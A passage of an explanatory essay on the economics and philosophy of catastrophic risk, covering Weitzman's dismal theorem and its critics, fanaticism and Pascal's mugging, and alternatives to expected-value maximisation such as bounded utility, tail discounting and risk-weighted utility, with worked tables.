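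Two probability distributions can assign similar probabilities to ordinary outcomes but very different probabilities to extreme ones. Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming by the end of the century, both chosen to give about a 10 per cent chance of at least 4.5 °C.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential) | Heavy tail (Pareto, α = 4/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
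| 6 °C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 °C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20 °C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

At 20 °C the probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 400. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution is right.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited data make heavy tails almost unavoidable. He asked how much people should give up today to provide one extra, certain unit of consumption in about two centuries. If consumption today is 1 and future consumption, after climate damage, is *C*, economists often assume that the utility of one extra future unit, called marginal utility, is *C*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much as people today, and 10,000 times as much to people who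 consume a hundredth as much. The amount to give up is proportional to expected marginal utility.

Suppose first that the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve with a known mean *m* and a known spread *s*. Expected marginal utility is then

exp(−η*m* + η²*s*²/2),

an ordinary finite number. But nobody knows *s*, and people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, *n*. Averaging over all the values that *s* might have turns the bell curve into a different one, Student's *t*, which looks much the same in the middle and has a heavy tail. If *x* is the size of the fall in the logarithm of consumption, the probability of a very large fall shrinks roughly like 1/*x*^(*n*+*k*), where *k* stands for the strength of prior knowledge. Marginal utility meanwhile grows like e^(η*x*). Their product is

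e^(η*x*) ÷ *x*^(*n*+*k*),

and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The expected value is therefore infinite however many observations there are. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means that society should give up nearly everything it has to make the future slightly safer.

The infinity arises because the product grows without limit at large *x*. With η = 2 and *n* + *k* = 10, the product is about 0.002 at *x* = 5, 0.05 at *x* = 10 and 23,000 at *x* = 20. Consumption is already down to 0.7 per cent of today's level at *x* = 5, and to two billionths of it at *x* = 20. With more data, the product starts growing at a higher *x* but still grows without limit, so the theorem depends on levels of consumption at which nobody could be alive.

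To avoid an infinite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption to represent death. He tied the floor to λ, which is like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. For one person the value is roughly 100 times a year's consumption, and he thought the figure for civilisation should be much higher. If η is 2 and the probability of the end of civilisation is *p*, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk is λ*p*/(1 + λ*p*). For a risk of 0.5 per cent, that is 33 per cent if λ is 100, 83 per cent if it is 1,000 and 98 per cent if it is 10,000. The answer is now finite, but it depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

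Weitzman thought climate change was the leading example of a heavy-tailed loss. Using 22 studies and a rough allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils, he estimated the chance of eventual warming above 10 °C at about 5 per cent and above 20 °C at about 1 per cent. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and argued that the uncertainty itself was a reason for concern. He worried less about asteroids because there is much more data on their orbits and past collisions. By his figures, extreme warming within two centuries was thousands of times more likely than the impact of a very large asteroid.

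### Nordhaus's and Pindyck's replies

The economist William Nordhaus objected first to the utility function. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero unless society spends $10 trillion to deflect it. If the utility function has no lower limit, like Bernoulli's, society should pay even if the probability of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so they don't act on the assumption that utility has no lower limit, which is what produces the infinity.

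He also pointed out that a heavy tail does not by itself make expected marginal utility infinite. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its normal level shrinks like *c*^*a*, expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least *a*. To estimate *a*, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found that *a* was about 4.2 for falls of more than about 15 per cent and about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70 per cent. (His draft sets the limit for η one unit higher, but his estimates come from cumulative frequencies, for which the limit is *a*.) On the figures for the worst disasters, the tail is heavy enough for the theorem if η is 3 but not if it is 2, and both values are within the usual range. Those disasters were also national, and most left the rest of the world able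 to trade and send aid. The data therefore weaken the claim that the theorem applies in practice, but they do not show what would happen in a worldwide collapse.

Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman had averaged the extreme percentiles of separate climate studies, which exaggerates the tail because it gives a small, imprecise study as much influence as a large one. His other objection was that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are the same under every option and cannot help us choose a policy.

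Pindyck accepted that the tail might be heavy and limited marginal utility instead. In his simple model, warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its normal level, and η is 2. The table applies his formulas to the two distributions above, with marginal utility rising as consumption falls to a chosen level and staying constant below it. Higher numbers mean that more spending on prevention is justified.

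| Marginal utility stops rising when consumption falls to | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of normal (5 °C) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% (10 °C) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% (20 °C) | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% (100 °C) | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

In the top row, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the heavy-tailed one because it puts more probability on moderate warming. Pindyck concluded that a significant chance of catastrophe is enough to justify precautions under either distribution, and that the heaviness of the tail does not by itself settle policy.

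But the right-hand column also supports Weitzman. Any limit makes the answer finite, but the answer changes eightfold between the first row and the fourth. With the thin tail, the limit soon stops affecting the answer. Weitzman had anticipated such limits in 2009, and later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities of the theorem (Weitzman 2011). His argument survives as a warning that an analyst who cuts off the tail at a convenient point may be choosing the answer. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, reached a similar position, finding no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis applies.

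### Several catastrophes at once

Pindyck also pointed out that a society willing to give up 10 per cent of its income to avoid any one of 12 possible catastrophes could not give up 120 per cent to avoid them all. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives a rule for choosing which ones to avert.

Their simplest example has two periods and two catastrophes. Consumption would be 1 in each period without catastrophes or spending on prevention. Each catastrophe is certain to halve consumption in the second period unless it is prevented, and preventing one costs a fixed share of consumption in both periods. Welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), which corresponds to η = 2. Welfare is always negative, so values closer to zero are better.

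| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare if each costs 35% | Welfare if each costs 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| One | **−4.62** | −4.29 |
| Both | −4.73 | **−4.08** |

Society would pay up to 40 per cent of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe while the other remains, and up to 60 per cent to prevent both. If each project costs 35 per cent, each passes a cost–benefit test on its own. But doing both is worse than doing one, because people who have already given up 35 per cent find the next sacrifice more painful and have less to fear from the remaining catastrophe. After preventing one, they should pay at most a third of what they have left to prevent the other.

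A second danger also raises the value of removing the first, because an extra unit of consumption matters more to people whom another disaster will make poor. If there were only one catastrophe, preventing it would be worth 33 per cent instead of 40. Thorstad's result is the opposite. In his analysis, other dangers lower the value of preventing extinction because they end the future that prevention was meant to save, whereas Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave survivors who are worse off.

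Dealing with the worst danger first and then reconsidering can also lead to the wrong policy. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If society could prevent only one, it should prevent the first. But when it can prevent more than one, the best policy is to prevent the second and third and leave the first.

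These effects are large only when the projects are very numerous or large compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of American output, so a government can assess it separately with little error. A government would have to assess a climate policy that costs 10 per cent of output together with other precautions, because paying for it would change the value of every other precaution.

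## Whether tiny probabilities may outweigh sure benefits

Shulman and Thornley could make their case without relying on tiny probabilities, because their programme would cut each American's risk of death by about 5.5 in 10,000. An individual donor has far less influence. In Tarsney's biosecurity example, $3,500 could either save about one life or lower the probability of human extinction by about 1 in 7 trillion, and someone who maximises expected value should choose the second. Philosophers disagree about whether such a small change in probability can justify that choice, however much is at stake.

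### Fanaticism for gains and for losses

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the thesis in two forms:

- **Gains:** for any finite gain *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite gain *y* such that a chance *p* of *y* is better than *x* for certain.
- **Losses:** for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* such that *x* for certain is better than a chance *p* of *y*.

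Someone who denies the claim about gains thinks that, for some sure gain and some probability, no prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure gain. Someone who denies the claim about losses thinks that, for some sure loss and some probability, accepting the loss is never better than running the risk, however terrible the possible outcome. One can accept fanaticism about losses and deny it about gains, and many people find it less strange to pay for protection against a remote disaster than for a remote chance of utopia.

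*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) treats fanaticism as a claim about what rationality requires. Fanatics think that everyone ought to have the preferences just described, while anti-fanatics think that everyone ought to have the opposite preferences for at least some sure benefits and some probabilities. A permissive view, between these two, holds that rationality requires neither.

Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. However small the probability *p*, a gamble on a prize worth more than *v*/*p* has a higher expected value than a sure gain of *v*. If there is no limit to how bad things can be, the same reasoning applies to losses. *In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives the example of a donor who can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value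 of 10⁹ lives, a million times that of the sure option. Because the stakes are finite, objections to Pascal's wager that depend on infinity do not apply.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom illustrated the problem in a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to repay him the next day by magic. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who puts the chance that the mugger will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal gives him the wallet.

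Pascal could have answered that larger promises are harder to believe. If every tenfold increase in the promise lowered his credence more than tenfold, raising the offer would reduce its expected value. A fanatic can therefore refuse this mugger. But fanaticism is the thesis that at any fixed probability, however small, some prize would be large enough to outweigh a sure benefit, so the reply does not make the thesis any easier to accept.

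Most people feel sure that Pascal should keep his wallet. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) warns against trusting that reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, but they do not show that ignoring a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion is also a mistake.

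Wilkinson adds that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, so even very unlikely gambles should eventually succeed if enough people take them. But eight billion people would be too few for the least likely gambles. If each took an independent gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of success, the chance that even one would succeed is about 1 in 125 million.

### A tiny chance and a tiny change

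Efforts to reduce existential risk seldom resemble the mugging. Barrett's research example becomes more realistic if there is a 1 per cent chance that the 10²⁷ lives will exist even if the donor gives nothing. The research then raises the probability from 1 per cent to 1 per cent plus 1 in 10¹⁸. Its expected value is still 10⁹ lives, but it now makes a tiny change to a probability that is not itself tiny.

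Tarsney points out that nearly all practical cases are like this. A voter slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. The $3,500 donation to biosecurity very slightly lowers a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and humanity will probably survive with or without the donation.

The donation can still be described as a 1 in 7 trillion chance of making all the difference. Tarsney thinks this description is misleading, because people should care about how things turn out and not about the difference they make. Barrett is more attracted to a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. The choice matters because a rule of ignoring only improbable *outcomes* would mean rejecting the research in the original example but accepting it if the outcome already had a 1 per cent chance of happening anyway, so someone who finds both gambles absurd needs a more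 general rule.

### The step-by-step argument

The best-known argument for fanaticism does not assume that people should maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

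The table shows a faster version, in which each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives saved by ten.

| Steps | Probability of success | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,375 | Just under 1 in a million | 10¹³⁷⁵ |

If every step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. The same reasoning applies to any sure benefit and any probability, however small, so it leads to fanaticism about gains.

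The argument for fanaticism has two premises. The first is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight cut in its probability. The second is that "better than" is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to deny one of these premises. Beckstead and Thomas call fanatical theories "reckless" and theories that deny the first premise "timid".

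Each step is attractive because it multiplies the payoff by ten, but the payoffs soon exceed anything that could happen. They reach Bostrom's 2013 figure of 10⁵² future lives after 52 steps, when the chance of success is still 59 per cent. For the chance to fall to 1 in a million by the time the payoff reaches 10⁵² lives, each 1 per cent cut in probability would have to add only about 9 per cent more lives. That trade still raises expected value, but refusing it no longer looks foolish. The argument is therefore more persuasive as a test of general principles than as advice about any real choice.

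Beckstead and Thomas defend the premise about slight cuts by dividing a single step into smaller ones. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new mechanism would save 10,000 instead, but in 1 per cent of wins it would malfunction and save 999. This seems clearly better. A further change would save 100,000 lives, or 998 after a malfunction. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if the mechanism malfunctions. Someone who accepts transitivity but prefers the original raffle must therefore reject one of these changes, and so hold that losing one life in an outcome with a 1 in 1,000 chance matters at least as much as saving ten times as many lives in an outcome 99 times as likely.

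Wilkinson thinks that one could still deny the premise, and adds a dilemma. Suppose that a 1 in a million chance of saving any number of lives, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. Could it be better than saving one? If it could, then changing only the number of lives saved, by multiplying it by 1,000 in both options, changes their ranking. If it could not, and the same is true of even smaller sure benefits, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no benefit at the lower probability is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The change in ranking seems easier to accept, because caution when the stakes are high is not obviously irrational.

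### Events that nobody can affect

Rejecting fanaticism can also make a choice depend on what happens in distant places. Suppose someone rejects one of the steps in the argument above and thinks that a 99 per cent chance of any number of lives is no better than a billion lives for certain. In the case below, adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, a galaxy that nobody on Earth can influence has a 99 per cent chance of containing a billion happy people. Project B would create a billion happy lives here, but only if the distant galaxy is empty. Project C would create 10²¹ happy lives here, but only if that galaxy is inhabited.

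| | 99% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 1 billion | 0 |
| Lives added by Project B | 0 | 1 billion |
| Lives added by Project C | 10²¹ | 0 |
| Total with B | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Total with C | 10²¹ + 1 billion | 0 |

Project C would create a trillion times as many lives as B, with 99 times the probability. Without the distant galaxy, C would obviously be better. But this person judges the projects by the total number of lives, including those in the distant galaxy. By that measure, B guarantees a billion lives and C has only a 99 per cent chance of more, so this person cannot call C better.

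Wilkinson's version concerns the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists still have much to learn about. Suppose someone thinks that a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving lives, however many, is no better than saving one for certain. This person is also very unsure how much good the ancient Indus Valley contained, and has a heavy-tailed distribution with half of its probability within 1,000 lives' worth of the middle value. Saving one life raises the chance that the total good, including the Indus Valley's, reaches that middle value by about 0.03 percentage points. The gamble raises it by 0.05 points, because the total would otherwise fall short in half of all cases, and the gamble makes up the shortfall in one in 1,000 of those. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also gives a better chance of reaching every other level. It therefore stochastically dominates the sure benefit,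 and this person must prefer it.

If archaeologists then discovered exactly how much good the Indus Valley had contained, this person would no longer be uncertain about it. Assuming that a known amount of past value makes no difference, they would go back to thinking the gamble was no better, whatever the archaeologists had found. Wilkinson considers it deeply irrational to make a judgement while knowing that any possible discovery would overturn it.

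### What is good for each person

Another argument for fanaticism is based on each person's prospects. Suppose eight billion people are about to die, and divide them into 1,000 groups of eight million. One policy picks a group at random and saves everyone in it. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving all eight billion and otherwise saves nobody. Under both policies, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival. If options are equally good whenever they give each person the same prospects, then a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving eight billion people is as good as saving eight million for certain. With enough people, including people who might exist in the future, the same argument works for any probability.

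But the all-or-nothing policy has a 99.9 per cent chance of ending in human extinction, and the other policy has none. It seems reasonable to care about this difference even though each person's chances are the same under both policies.

Tarsney makes the point with a case in which a black hole will destroy the Earth and humanity has time to build only one of two starships. Each design works only if a different theory of physics is true, and the theories are equally likely. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If the second is true, humanity is probably alone. The choice of ship doesn't affect anyone's chances, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the one that works if humanity is alone, because intelligent life will then almost certainly continue somewhere. This also weakens the argument from distant galaxies, because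 the preference depends on civilisations that nobody on Earth can affect.

### Trading with a fanatic

Fanatics have their own difficulties, beginning with the St Petersburg game. If fanaticism is true, then for any good outcome there is a second so good that a 1 in 2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so good that a 1 in 4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A fanatic, even one who does not maximise expected value, would therefore prefer a game that offers all these outcomes with these probabilities to every prize the game could give.

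Tarsney shows how this preference leads to a bad sequence of choices. The table adapts his example to three games whose prizes are lives saved. A blue coin decides both blue games, and a separate green coin decides the third.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Plus | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2ⁿ + 2 |
| Blue Minus | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2ⁿ + 1 |
| Green | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2ⁿ |

Someone who maximises expected lives saved first chooses between Blue Plus and Blue Minus. A player who chooses Blue Plus will see its result and can then exchange it for a game of Green. Any result of Blue Plus is finite and Green has infinite expected value, so the fanatic knows in advance that they would make the exchange. They are therefore choosing between Green and Blue Minus. Blue Minus offers the same probabilities as Green but saves one more life in each outcome, so the fanatic chooses it. But choosing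 Blue Plus and keeping the result would have saved one more life than Blue Minus however the coin landed.

Fanatics could resolve at the start to keep the result of Blue Plus, but it is unclear why an old plan should override what they now rationally prefer. They could also accept that, in games with infinitely many possible prizes, rational people sometimes do worse than they might have done. This reply is tolerable because nobody will ever run such a game. But fanatics cannot dismiss the game merely as unrealistic, because their own thesis is about unlimited prizes.

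Fanaticism also leads to a form of Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite benefit outweighs every finite benefit. A fanatic would give up any finite benefit for a chance, however small, of some much larger finite one, and an infinite benefit with the same chance would be better still. Barrett objects that fanatics would then have to spend their lives looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value.

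### Principles that support both sides

Russell found that the principles behind the two arguments from distant events also count against fanaticism. Wilkinson relied on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Fanatics violate this principle, because Blue Minus is better than Green, but they would prefer Green once they knew the result of Blue Minus, whatever it was.

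Beckstead and Thomas's argument assumes that lives elsewhere make no difference to which option is better here. Russell shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, applying this assumption without restriction contradicts stochastic dominance. His example uses three games, W, X and Y, whose outcomes depend on which toss produces the first head and on one extra coin.

| | Extra coin heads: first head on toss 1, 2, 3 … | Extra coin tails: first head on toss 1, 2, 3 … |
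|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

X has a 1 in 2 chance of one life, a 1 in 4 chance of three and a 1 in 8 chance of seven. W has the same chances of two, four and eight, so W is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. If distant lives make no difference, then having W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations produce the same number of lives in every case, so neither can be better.

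Restricting the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction, and the restricted principle again supports fanaticism. But the reason for believing the principle was that things outside our influence seem irrelevant, and that reason applies equally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true and thinks every consistent view is very strange.

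Barrett argues that this kind of symmetry favours moderation, his name for rejecting fanaticism. He holds that some of the arguments for fanaticism count against only particular moderate theories, and that the rest raise almost the same problems for fanatics.

The theories Barrett rejects include those that put an upper limit on value or utility. Suppose that the world almost certainly contains 10¹⁰ people but has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of containing only one. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is large, and the other adds a single life if it is small. If 10¹⁰ lives are already close enough to the limit, such a theory ranks the second option higher. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical, because it ranks a tiny chance of a tiny gain above near-certainty of an enormous one.

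Common sense supports moderation, so Barrett thinks moderation can be defended even if the other arguments are evenly balanced. Wilkinson distrusts common sense about small probabilities and would not count it in moderation's favor.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Tarsney tests a rule that applies to tiny changes in substantial probabilities as well as to tiny chances. Under this rule, a large enough sure improvement is better than a small enough shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better that outcome is. In the example below, the sure improvement is one more life saved and the shift is one in three, which is unrealistically large but keeps the table short. The three columns are equally likely.

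| Option | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each move down the table saves one more life in every column, then takes away four in a single column. The rule favours every move, because the improvement is certain and the loss affects only one column, so it ranks B above A, C above B and D above C. But A saves four lives for certain and D saves three, so A must be better than D, and the preferences are circular. If the rule ignores probability shifts of 1 in a million, a table with a million columns leads from 1,000,001 lives saved for certain to 1,000,000 in a million moves.

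To keep the rule, one must accept circular preferences, deny that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, or claim that some outcomes are so good that nothing could improve them. Tarsney considers circular preferences the least implausible of these, but still a very serious problem. They would be hard to exploit in practice, because exploiting someone who ignored shifts in probability below 1 in 10¹⁵ could take at least 10¹⁵ trades.

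The result means that a theory without circular preferences will sometimes favour a tiny change in probability over a sure benefit. For example, if utility has an upper limit and a very good future is already likely, saving one more life may add almost no utility, and a tiny cut in the risk of extinction may add more. The result does not refute people who reject only gambles like the mugging.

### A range of permissible attitudes

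Tarsney concludes that complete fanaticism is irrational because of the bad sequence of choices, and that fully general anti-fanaticism is irrational because of the circle. A range of attitudes between these extremes is rationally permissible. One person may follow expected value through any finite list of options, however extreme the stakes, and another may stop giving extra weight to larger prizes much earlier.

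A person may also have no settled preference between a safe bet and a long shot, but they then have to let earlier choices limit later ones. Someone who turns down a sure $100 for a gamble should not later trade the gamble for $99, even if they initially had no preference between the gamble and either sum.

This view has drawbacks for both sides. It gives up the principle that options are equally good whenever they give each person the same prospects. It also implies that someone could rationally give up a wonderful future for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a far better one. For the donor with $3,500, the view implies that expected value alone does not make biosecurity the only rational choice. Two donors who agree on every estimate and on the value of every life could choose differently without either making a mistake.

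## Alternatives to maximising expected value

A donor who is free to depart from expected value still needs a rule for choosing, and philosophers have proposed several. The $3,500 donation is a good test of each, because it can either save one life or lower a 1 per cent risk of extinction by about 1 in 7 trillion. Lowering the risk has 14,000 times the expected value of saving the life. The other rules reject some gambles that maximising expected value would favour, but they agree with it about extinction surprisingly often.

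### Bounded utility

The most orthodox alternative keeps expected utility and puts a limit on utility. More value always brings more utility, but later additions count for less and less, and the total never reaches the limit. A simple function of this kind is

u(n) = n/(n + k),

where n is the number of good lives and k is the number at which utility reaches half its limit of 1. Suppose first that n counts only the lives a person saves, and that k is 1,000. Saving one life for certain then has a utility of about 0.001. A one in a million chance of saving any number of lives, however large, has an expected utility below 0.000001, so this person can turn down Pascal's mugger.

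The result changes if n counts all the good lives still to come. Suppose there will be 10¹⁰ of them if humanity dies out this century and 10¹⁷ if it survives. The table gives the donor's expected gain in utility from each use of the $3,500.

| k | Saving one life | Lowering extinction risk | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.7 × 10⁻¹³ | Saving a life, by 3.6 to 1 |
| 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | Lowering the risk, by 140 to 1 |
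| 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Lowering the risk, by 27,000 to 1 |

In the bottom row, bounded utility favours lowering the risk nearly twice as strongly as expected value does, because an extra life adds little utility to a future that will probably be very good anyway. Saving a life is the better choice only in the top row, where the limit is so low that even a world that ends this century has half the maximum possible utility.

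Beckstead and Thomas object that an upper limit on utility makes people absurdly cautious. Suppose ten billion years of happy life already has nearly the maximum utility, and a fair coin will decide between that life and an hour of misery. Someone offers to replace the ten billion years with 10⁸⁰ years, in exchange for one more second of misery if the coin lands the other way. Bounded utility can require refusing the offer. A lower limit causes the opposite problem. Near it, people would risk making a terrible outcome far worse for a small chance of slight relief, even though further years of suffering do not seem to matter any less than the first.

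One reply is to move the limits, so that utility rises in exact proportion to value up to some unimaginably large number and flattens only beyond it. This removes the strange results from every realistic choice. But within that range the rule is the same as maximising expected value, so it would not help a donor who adopted it to avoid long shots.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicholas Smith (in 2014) and Bradley Monton (in 2019) revived Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal to treat very small probabilities as zero. A person who follows it has to decide what to discard. It could be improbable *states*, meaning ways the world might be, such as an asteroid being on course to hit the Earth. It could be improbable *outcomes*, such as a particular number of deaths. Or it could be the *tails*, the very best and very worst outcomes of each option. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the most natural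 reading of each version gives these results:

| Discard | The mugger's offer | Removing a 1 in 1.5 million risk of extinction by asteroid | Cutting total extinction risk from 10.0001% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Outcomes | Ignored | Counts, if total extinction risk is above the threshold | Counts |
| Tails | Ignored | Counts, if total extinction risk is above the threshold | Counts |

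The rules in the first two rows are unreliable because their results depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of saving about a million people. That outcome is well above the threshold. But if the exact number is equally likely to be anything from 900,001 to 1,100,000, each exact outcome has a probability of 1 in 20 million, and the rule discards them all. Beckstead and Thomas give the extreme case of a prize of some random length of happy life between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so the rule discards the whole prize. One can instead discard only outcomes that are much less probable than the most likely one. This always leaves something to compare, but splitting an outcome into slightly different versions can still change the answer.

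Tail discounting avoids this. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that orders each option's outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a fixed amount of probability at each end, and compares the expected values of the remaining outcomes. It uses the ends only to break ties. Splitting an outcome makes no difference, because the pieces stay next to each other in the ordering.

The same feature explains why the rule does not dismiss a tiny cut in a substantial risk. Take a 10.0001 per cent risk of extinction and set aside 0.01 per cent at each end. The slice at the bottom comes out of extinction and the slice at the top comes out of survival:

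- Before the cut, 9.9901% extinction and 89.9899% survival remain.
- After the cut, 9.9900% extinction and 89.9900% survival remain.

The one-in-a-million improvement still counts in full, because it lies at the boundary between extinction and survival, far from either end. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, it is worth about 100 billion lives, the same as under expected value. A cut of the same size would count for nothing if it took the risk from 0.0001 per cent to zero, because extinction would then lie entirely within the bottom slice.

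So a longtermist can discount small probabilities and change very little. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues for this conclusion and rejects the suggestion that existential risks are too improbable to count. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent is 100 times Buffon's threshold.

One version, which Tarsney calls quantile discounting, does rank the cut below saving one life. It compares two options at each quantile of their possible outcomes and ranks higher the one that is better at almost all of them, however large the difference at the rest. Saving one life makes the world slightly better at 999,999 of every million quantiles, while the cut makes it vastly better at only one. Tarsney thinks this is the most natural way to respect the intuition, but it leads to circular preferences.

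Tail discounting has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it treats a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives as no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it, even if the two differ by only a few trillionths of a per cent. A vague threshold might make this less objectionable, since it is also vague which gambles are objectionable.

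Kosonen has also shown that people who discount tails can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose a donor ignores the best and worst outcomes, up to a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each end. The donor holds ticket B for a draw that has a 1 in 100 chance of success. If the draw succeeds, B gives a 1 in 50 chance of saving a billion people, while ticket A would save 100 people for certain. Before the draw, B has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing any good, which the donor ignores, so the donor pays a dollar to exchange it for A. If the draw succeeds, B's chance rises to 1 in 50, which is too large to ignore, and the donor pays another dollar to get B back. Keeping B throughout would have produced the same result without the payments. A donor who foresees the second trade can avoid the loss by refusing the first or resolving never to make the second, but either option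 means departing from the rule at one of the two moments.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Another reason to depart from expected value applies even when no probabilities are tiny. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species exactly as much as the last. One nature reserve is certain to show her 49 new species, and another has an even chance of showing her 100 or none. Under expected utility theory, she must prefer the second because its expected number of new species is 50, but choosing the first seems sensible.

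The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in 2013 that permits this. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …,

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ is the probability of getting at least u₃, and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a half chance of 100 and otherwise nothing is worth

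0 + (½)² × 100 = **25**,

so this person would take a sure 26 instead. With this particular function, a gamble is worth the average result for someone who plays it twice and keeps the worse prize.

The theory does not avoid fanaticism. A chance p of a prize y is worth r(p) × y, which can grow without limit if y can. With r(p) = p², a one in a million chance of saving lives is better than saving one life for certain if it would save more than a trillion lives, instead of more than a million. Caution at first makes preventing extinction look more urgent. If the only possibilities are extinction and a good future, extinction is the worst outcome, and squaring the probability of the good future almost doubles the value of a small cut in a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

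Pettigrew reverses this result by adding a future worse than extinction. His model has four possible futures, with value measured in years of extremely happy life. The last column gives each future's weight when r(p) = p².

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years of happiness for ten billion people | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| A long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98% |
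| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 2% |
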